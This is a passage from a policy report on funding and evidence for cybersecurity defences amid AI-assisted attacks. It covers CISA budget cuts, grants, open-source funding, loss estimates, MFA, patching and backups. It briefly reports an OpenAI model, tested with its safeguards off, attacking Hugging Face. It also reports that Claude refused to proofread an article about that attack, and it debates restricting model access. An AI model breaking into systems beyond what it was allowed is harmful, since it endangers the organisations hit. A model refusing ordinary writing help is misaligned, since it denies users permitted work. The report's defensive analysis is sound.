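The United States has cut its main civilian cyber agency, CISA, while the number of disclosed flaws has doubled. CISA had a budget of about $2.9 billion in 2025. For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut this by $495 million, about 17%, while a House committee proposed reducing it to about $2.7 billion. The agency's staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, and experienced people have continued to leave. Hendrix and Faler note that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led vulnerability response, has left that post since August.

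CISA also pays for most of the central work on the CVE list, which organizations around the world rely on. In April 2025 the contract for running the list came within a day of expiring before the agency extended it for 11 months.

Federal cybersecurity grants to states and cities are small by comparison. The 2021 infrastructure law provided $1 billion for them over four years, ending with $100 million for 2025. States must pass at least 80% to local governments. There are about 90,000 of these, counting school and water districts, so the whole $100 million would come to about $1,100 each. For 2025, a state or town generally also had to cover 40% of a project's cost, which the towns with the weakest defences may be least able to afford.

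In January 2026, Britain announced a plan for government cybersecurity, backed by more than £210 million. A few months earlier, it had guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover after a cyberattack stopped the carmaker's production. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because a guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the company repays the loan. But the guarantee does show how quickly a government can find support after an attack that threatens thousands of jobs.

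The European Union offered €145.5 million in June 2025 for research and for helping small companies and public bodies protect themselves. Of this, €30 million was for hospitals and other health-care providers. The EU has also set aside €36 million over three years for a reserve of private experts who can help after large attacks. The reserve could help a hospital recover, but it won't pay to replace old equipment beforehand.

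### Money for open-source maintainers

In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid open-source maintainers on behalf of corporate users, 60% of maintainers described themselves as unpaid. The same year, economists at Harvard and the University of Toronto estimated that companies would have to spend $8.8 trillion to replace the open-source software they use if it did not exist. That estimate unrealistically assumes each company would write its own replacement, but even a thousandth of it would be $8.8 billion.

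The programmes that pay maintainers are tiny by comparison. GitHub started a fund in late 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects, or $10,000 each. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds maintenance of widely used software with public money, had invested more than €20 million by the end of 2024. Its contracts pay for specific work, so they can cover the dull parts of maintenance that volunteers avoid. This is probably the better model for security, since a one-off grant of $10,000 will not pay anyone to handle security reports the following year.

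### How large are the losses?

Supporters of more spending often compare these budgets with the cost of cybercrime. The most quoted figure is a forecast by the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, or about 9% of world GDP. Complaints to the FBI reported $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. World security spending is about 2% of the Cybersecurity Ventures figure and 15 times the FBI figure.

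The FBI's figure of $16.6 billion is certainly too low. It covers mostly American victims, excludes the many who never file a complaint, and leaves out much of the cost of lost business. Its total for ransomware in 2024 was about $12.5 million, less than the $22 million ransom that UnitedHealth paid that year. But most of the $16.6 billion came from fraud, such as fake investments, which patching a hospital's servers would not prevent.

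The $10.5 trillion figure has the opposite problem. It includes stolen money, lost productivity, stolen designs and damage to reputation, some of which nobody can measure, and assumes that losses grow by 15% a year. If losses had grown that fast, they would have doubled every five years, and company accounts and insurance claims should show it.

Surveys are not much better, because a few large losses can determine the result. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research showed in 2011 how this happens. If one person in a survey of 1,000 reports losing $50,000, the average loss is $50. Applied to 200 million adults, that becomes $10 billion, based on one unchecked answer. People cannot report a loss below zero, so mistakes tend to push the estimate up.

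How much to spend depends on how much loss an additional dollar would prevent, so even a good estimate of total losses would not be enough to determine it.

### Who receives least?

Small public operators and open-source maintainers seem to receive the least outside help relative to the harm a failure could cause. Rough averages show the difference in scale, although actual funding is uneven.

| Recipients | Support | Number | Average |
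|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing members | Up to $100 million in credits | About 200 | Up to $500,000 |
| Open-source projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws | $4 million donated to foundations | 680 | About $5,900 |
| American water systems serving more than 10,000 people | Just over $9 million in federal grants | Over 4,000 | About $2,000 |
| American local governments | $100 million in federal grants for 2025 | About 90,000 | About $1,100 |

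Credits for large companies also protect others. When Microsoft uses Mythos to fix Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, so a dollar may prevent more harm at Microsoft than at one clinic. But Microsoft could have paid for that work itself, and the update doesn't help a hospital that has no one to install it.

The smallest water systems may be the worst placed to pay for cybersecurity. More than 90% of America's community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, which makes them too small to qualify for the $9 million in grants. They can apply to the general waterworks funds, but the same money is also needed for work such as fixing leaking pipes, so a new login system may not get funded.

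## What should the money buy, and what could work instead of it?

An organisation with little money for security should start with the openings attackers already use. It should take remote logins and control pages off the open internet where it can, put a second login check on the rest, install urgent patches, and practise restoring its backups. These measures address the weaknesses behind most known AI-assisted break-ins, although nearly all the evidence on how well they work predates the strongest models. Keeping those models away from attackers can give organisations more time to do this work but cannot replace it.

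### Basic measures or AI defences?

The break-in at Hugging Face set off an argument about what defenders should buy. In TechFinitive's *Hugging Face attack isn't an AI wake-up call*, Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems blamed excessive privileges and poorly separated systems, and wrote, "You don't need an AI defender to fix those things." Roman Stanek, who runs the software company GoodData.AI, added that people had known about most such weaknesses for 20 years and nobody wanted to pay to fix them. Stanek's point also supports spending more, but on routine work such as restricting privileges and separating systems.

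A panel of security trainers and analysts took a similar view in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. Joshua Wright found no new techniques in the attack and rated the models well below the best human attackers. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, predicted a difficult period but not a catastrophe, and warned against writing strategy in a panic.

The National Academies experts, by contrast, argue that organisations without AI defences will face autonomous attacks on a scale that human defenders can't handle. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further. They want defenders to build attacking AI themselves, confine it to audited cyber ranges, and use what it learns to train agents that can only defend. Their case is largely economic and resembles the argument about trailing-edge organisations,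 which is that small targets become worth attacking when attempts are cheap.

This is a good reason to expect more attacks on small organisations, but it doesn't follow that only AI can stop them. Changing a factory password blocks an AI agent that tries the old one, just as it blocks a person. The case for AI defences is stronger in detection, because an attacking agent that keeps changing its methods can get past software that looks for known patterns.

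Both sides want defenders to use AI. The SANS panel recommended using it to read security logs, since no human team could keep up with a swarm of attacking agents. The National Academies experts also want better everyday security practice. The two sides disagree mostly about what to buy next, and the right choice depends on the buyer. A water utility with default passwords should change them before it considers an AI product, while a bank that did this years ago may get more from better monitoring.

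As attacks take less money and effort, closing an opening altogether becomes more valuable compared with making it harder to use. If a pump controller has no connection to the internet, even a million attempts from the internet will fail. But if a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 times as often will get through about as often as before the filter was added.

### What the data on basic measures can show

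Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that use five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, limited access, malware protection and prompt updates. Certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy, according to 2022 data cited in the British technology ministry's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (DSIT, 2024). The basic certificate costs a small firm a few hundred pounds. But we can't attribute the whole difference in claims to the scheme, because certified organisations may be more careful to begin with, and many told the ministry's researchers that they would probably have adopted the protections anyway.

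The ministry also cites an estimate that the protections deal with 99% of flaws open to attack from the internet. In a later exercise of this kind, researchers picked 200 known flaws at random and checked them against four invented companies. The protections fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that affected at least one company. But Woods and Seymour point out in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) that real attackers don't choose flaws at random and real companies don't always install patches on time.

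Woods and Seymour's review covers 18 studies of real organisations, 11 of them from industry. Reducing the number of systems and services open to attack consistently ranked as the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. Few of the studies could separate cause from correlation.

One of the largest sources is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), in which the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021.

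| Measure | How many times likelier an incident was without it | Share of organisations that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
| Software that controls administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced protection on individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A team or outside service that monitors alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| High-severity patches within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
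| Critical patches within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |
| Second login check, applied broadly | 1.44 | Not reported |

These ratios are correlations, and Marsh McLennan considered each measure on its own. The 5.58 compares nearly all the organisations with the 4% that lacked the software, which may have neglected many other protections too. The patching figures also look odd, because fixing critical flaws quickly should help at least as much as fixing less serious ones. A likely explanation is that only very well-run organisations patch the less serious flaws within a week.

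The ranking also changed in the company's 2025 update, described in Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*. The top four no longer included secure settings but did include rehearsing for incidents, although organisations that rehearsed were only 13% less likely to have a serious incident. The table is more useful as a list of what safer organisations do than as a buying order.

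### Second login checks

Multifactor authentication adds a second login check, usually a code or a tap on a phone. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied Microsoft business accounts from April to September 2022 and estimated that intruders got into about 1% of accounts without the check and 0.0079% with it, a reduction of 99.22%.

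Careful customers may be more likely to turn the check on, which would exaggerate its effect. Another result from the same study largely avoids this problem. When attackers tried to use leaked passwords for 7,861 protected accounts, the check stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with about 1% for Microsoft's app. Microsoft sells the login service, so it has an interest in these results, but the effect is too large for modest errors to explain.

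The benefit to a whole organisation is smaller because an intruder may need only one account. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts with the risks Meyer and colleagues estimated, and that each account's risk is independent. If every account has the check, an intruder has about an 8% chance of getting into at least one. If 50 accounts lack it, the chance rises to 44%. This may be partly why Marsh McLennan found little benefit except where clients required the check broadly. Clients that required it for administrators were no safer, by that measure, than those that did not.

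Microsoft includes a basic version of this login check with its business accounts, so the main costs are setting it up, helping staff who lock themselves out, and dealing with old systems that don't support it. The check does nothing against a flaw that lets someone in without logging in. A fake website can also collect the password and the code together. Physical security keys prevent this by responding only to the real site, and cost roughly $25 to $50 each. Marsh McLennan found that companies with login checks that resist such tricks were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than those with weaker ones, though this is again a correlation.

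### Fewer openings and smaller break-ins

Insurers have good data on remote access because they can scan their customers' systems from outside. Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data covers more than 100,000 policyholders, found that companies whose private-network login page was open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident. Companies with internet-exposed remote-desktop programs, which let someone operate an office computer from elsewhere, were three to eight times as likely, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026).

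At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from another cyber insurer, traces 87% of its 2025 ransomware claims to these two kinds of remote access and none to email. One claim in three began with devices made by one company, SonicWall. A company that needs remote access may therefore reduce its risk by switching products, though attackers could target a popular replacement next.

Limited permissions and separated networks reduce the damage an intruder can do after getting in. If each account can reach only what its owner needs, a thief with a receptionist's password can read appointments but not change the software on a scanner. Similarly, a barrier between a water utility's office network and its pumps keeps someone who breaks into the office network from reaching the pumps. Field evidence on separation is scarce because outside scans can't see a company's internal network. Still, the mechanism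 is simple, and the intruder at Hugging Face gained much of its reach from one account with too many permissions.

Most of the cost is skilled labour, because someone has to work out which systems depend on each other before putting a barrier between them. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance told the SANS panel to start with the one to three most important groups of applications. The barriers fail if an intruder gets an administrator's account that works on both sides, or finds a flaw in the device between the two sides. They also can't protect anything the stolen account was allowed to reach.

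### Patches for the flaws that attackers use

In Coalition's 2023 data, cited by Woods and Seymour, customers with an unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely, so replacing old software may prevent more claims than patching the rest faster. But unsupported software may also be a sign of a small budget, which brings other weaknesses.

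Patching every flaw within a week would be expensive, and most of the work would be wasted because attackers exploit so few of them. Woods and Seymour prefer public lists that help defenders choose what to patch, such as CISA's list of flaws known to be under attack. VulnCheck's rate for 2026 works out to about 27 exploited flaws a week across all software, and a typical hospital runs only some of the affected products. A small team could manage that number but could not keep up with 100,000 disclosures.

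But a flaw joins such a list only after someone has exploited it, so a hospital that waits for the list accepts a small risk of being among the first victims. It makes sense to patch internet-facing systems without waiting for the list, and to use it for the rest. Neither policy helps against a stolen password or a flaw with no patch.

### Backups that someone has tried to restore

Backups let a victim rebuild its systems without paying the criminals for a decryption key. They have to be separate from the main network and have their own passwords, because intruders try to destroy any copies they can reach. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reconstructed 45 incidents and found nine ransomware cases in which backups could have helped with recovery.

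Having backups may not be enough. In a 2022 study cited by Woods and Seymour, ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay than victims without them. But 65% of those who were able to recover paid, compared with 84% of those who were not. The difference is nearly circular, since victims who can recover have less reason to pay, but it suggests that many organisations had backups that did not work when needed. They would have found this out from a practice restoration, which takes some staff time.

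Insurers credit backups with reducing losses, but their figures conflict. Claims Journal (2026) reports that average ransom payments at the insurer Cowbell fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025, which the company attributes partly to better preparation. Coalition's average ransomware loss fell by 19% in 2025, to $262,000, while At-Bay's rose by 16%, to $508,000. At-Bay also gives averages of $510,000 for the roughly one-third of attacks that interrupted business and $168,000 for the rest. Those imply an overall average of about $282,000 rather than $508,000, so At-Bay's figures must come from different sets of claims.

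Backups don't stop criminals from publishing what they have stolen. In Coalition's 2025 data, attackers stole data in 85% of ransomware claims. Average losses were $138,000 when they only locked the victim's systems, $205,000 when they only stole data, and $299,000 when they did both. Keeping a smaller amount of sensitive data is the cheapest protection against theft, but a hospital can't delete its patients' records.

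### Software with fewer flaws to find

Memory-safe languages and formal verification are mainly for software makers. They prevent flaws instead of finding them, which would also leave maintainers with fewer AI-generated bug reports to review.

In C and C++, the older languages behind most operating systems, a programmer's mistake can easily cause a memory error. Languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these errors, either by refusing to compile the faulty program or by stopping it when the error happens. Google began writing much of Android's new code in such languages around 2019. By its count, memory flaws fell from 223 that year to fewer than 50 in 2024, and from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24%. Google had no comparison group, but the mechanism is well understood and the fall is large.

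Google left most of the old code alone. Flaws are most common in recent code, so writing only the new parts in a safer language prevents many of them at a fraction of the cost of rewriting everything. Programmers still have to learn the language and connect the new parts to the old. A safer language also wouldn't have prevented the missing permission check in the invented hospital booking program. Stenberg estimated in 2021 that about half of curl's vulnerabilities came from mistakes particular to C, so the other half could have occurred in any language.

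Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires for every input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to compilers, the tools that turn programmers' code into working programs. They found more than 325 bugs in widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of one called CompCert, despite spending about six years of computer time testing it.

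The best-known verified operating-system core, seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years. Verification has therefore made sense mainly for small components whose failure would be disastrous. The National Academies experts expect AI to make verification part of continuous defence, which is plausible if AI can write most of the proofs. People would still have to get the specification right. If nobody specified that patients may see only their own results, the booking program could be verified and still have the flaw.

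### Someone to answer the alarm

Monitoring software records what happens on each computer and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. AI can group related alarms, dismiss the harmless ones and reconstruct an attack, as it did for Hugging Face.

Insurance claims to At-Bay suggest that software alone is not enough. The criminal group Akira caused more than 40% of the insurer's ransomware claims in 2025, and 60% of its victims had leading protection software on their computers. The only victims who escaped full encryption also had people monitoring their systems around the clock. Two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends.

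At-Bay sells such monitoring, and none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim that year. How much this shows depends on how many customers there were. Coalition's ransomware claim rate was 0.32%. If the same rate applied and Akira caused 40% of the claims, 1,000 unmonitored companies would make only one or two Akira claims a year, so a year with none would not be unusual.

The evidence for AI in particular is no stronger. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, an IBM survey found that breaches cost over $2 million less on average at companies that used AI and automation extensively in security. Those companies probably also had larger security teams, and the survey is from 2024, so it covers much older tools than today's models.

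Round-the-clock monitoring is expensive for an organisation to do alone. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes at least five employees once leave is included. At $150,000 each, they cost $750,000 a year, which is most of the security budget of a typical company with $100 million in revenue. Small organisations therefore have to share an outside service. AI could reduce the price, but it can also misjudge an alarm, as happened at Hugging Face.

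Current AI intruders are fairly easy to notice, as Britain's NCSC observed in March 2026. The agent at Hugging Face, for example, repeated many of its actions, but Rob T. Lee of SANS pointed out that nobody had told it to be quiet. The panel recommended cheap decoys, such as a fake password that no employee has any reason to use. An intruder who tries it sets off an alarm, however they got in. Even a good alarm may come too late, because some Akira attacks took only minutes from entry to encryption.

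### Could restricting AI models replace some of this?

Restricting access to the most capable models costs a hospital nothing and protects it even if it never installs a patch. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. The company also believes that its ordinary safeguards, which it had switched off for testing, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, but it is reasonable because the safeguards would have made the models much more likely to refuse the task.

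The limits also hinder defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, and acknowledged that they would block some useful defensive work. The programmer Simon Willison found that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that such limits may make people less safe, because Chinese open-weight models appear to have no comparable ones.

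Trusted access is meant to solve this problem. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, after many had complained of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders should get advanced AI before attackers can use it on a large scale. Anthropic's programme for vetted security teams is based on the same reasoning.

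The difficulty is deciding how many organisations to trust. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting a criminal use its access, through a dishonest employee or a stolen password. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%. With 10,000, it is almost certain. Yet even 10,000 would cover only a small share of America's water systems, before counting hospitals and towns. Giving organisations different levels of access reduces this problem, because a utility that wants its code checked doesn't need a model that can attack other networks. The developer can also watch for misuse and withdraw access, which it can't do with a model that people run themselves.

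### Who gets left out

Early access to AI models has favoured large firms, and those in Mosk's study found many more flaws with that access. OpenAI's newer programme for front-line defenders is open to utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. In principle this corrects the imbalance, but an organisation with no security staff may have nobody to apply or to act on what the model finds.

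The inequality between countries is harder to fix because governments can decide who gets a model. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 only to customers approved by the Trump administration, while saying that such approval should not become the long-term default. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, the more specialised one returned first, mainly to approved American institutions. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

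Most countries can't escape this dependence by training their own leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems, and that the cost of the most advanced ones grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, regional cooperation, and open-weight models that a country can run on its own computers, along with continued spending on basic security. They compare the situation with satellite navigation, where Europe decided it needed its own system although the United States had not denied its allies GPS.

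Open-weight models make a good backup for defenders, but their spread weakens the case for restrictions. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available", because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't recall the files. Export controls on encryption similarly failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software. AI models are harder to create than encryption programs, so controls can delay their spread for longer, but a released model is just as easy to copy.

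The restrictions still have some value. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers will lose access to each new model for about that long, giving defenders a new lead each time. How much that helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. A browser maker can find and fix hundreds of flaws in that time. Overloaded open-source maintainers would gain little even from a longer lead unless someone also paid for the repairs.
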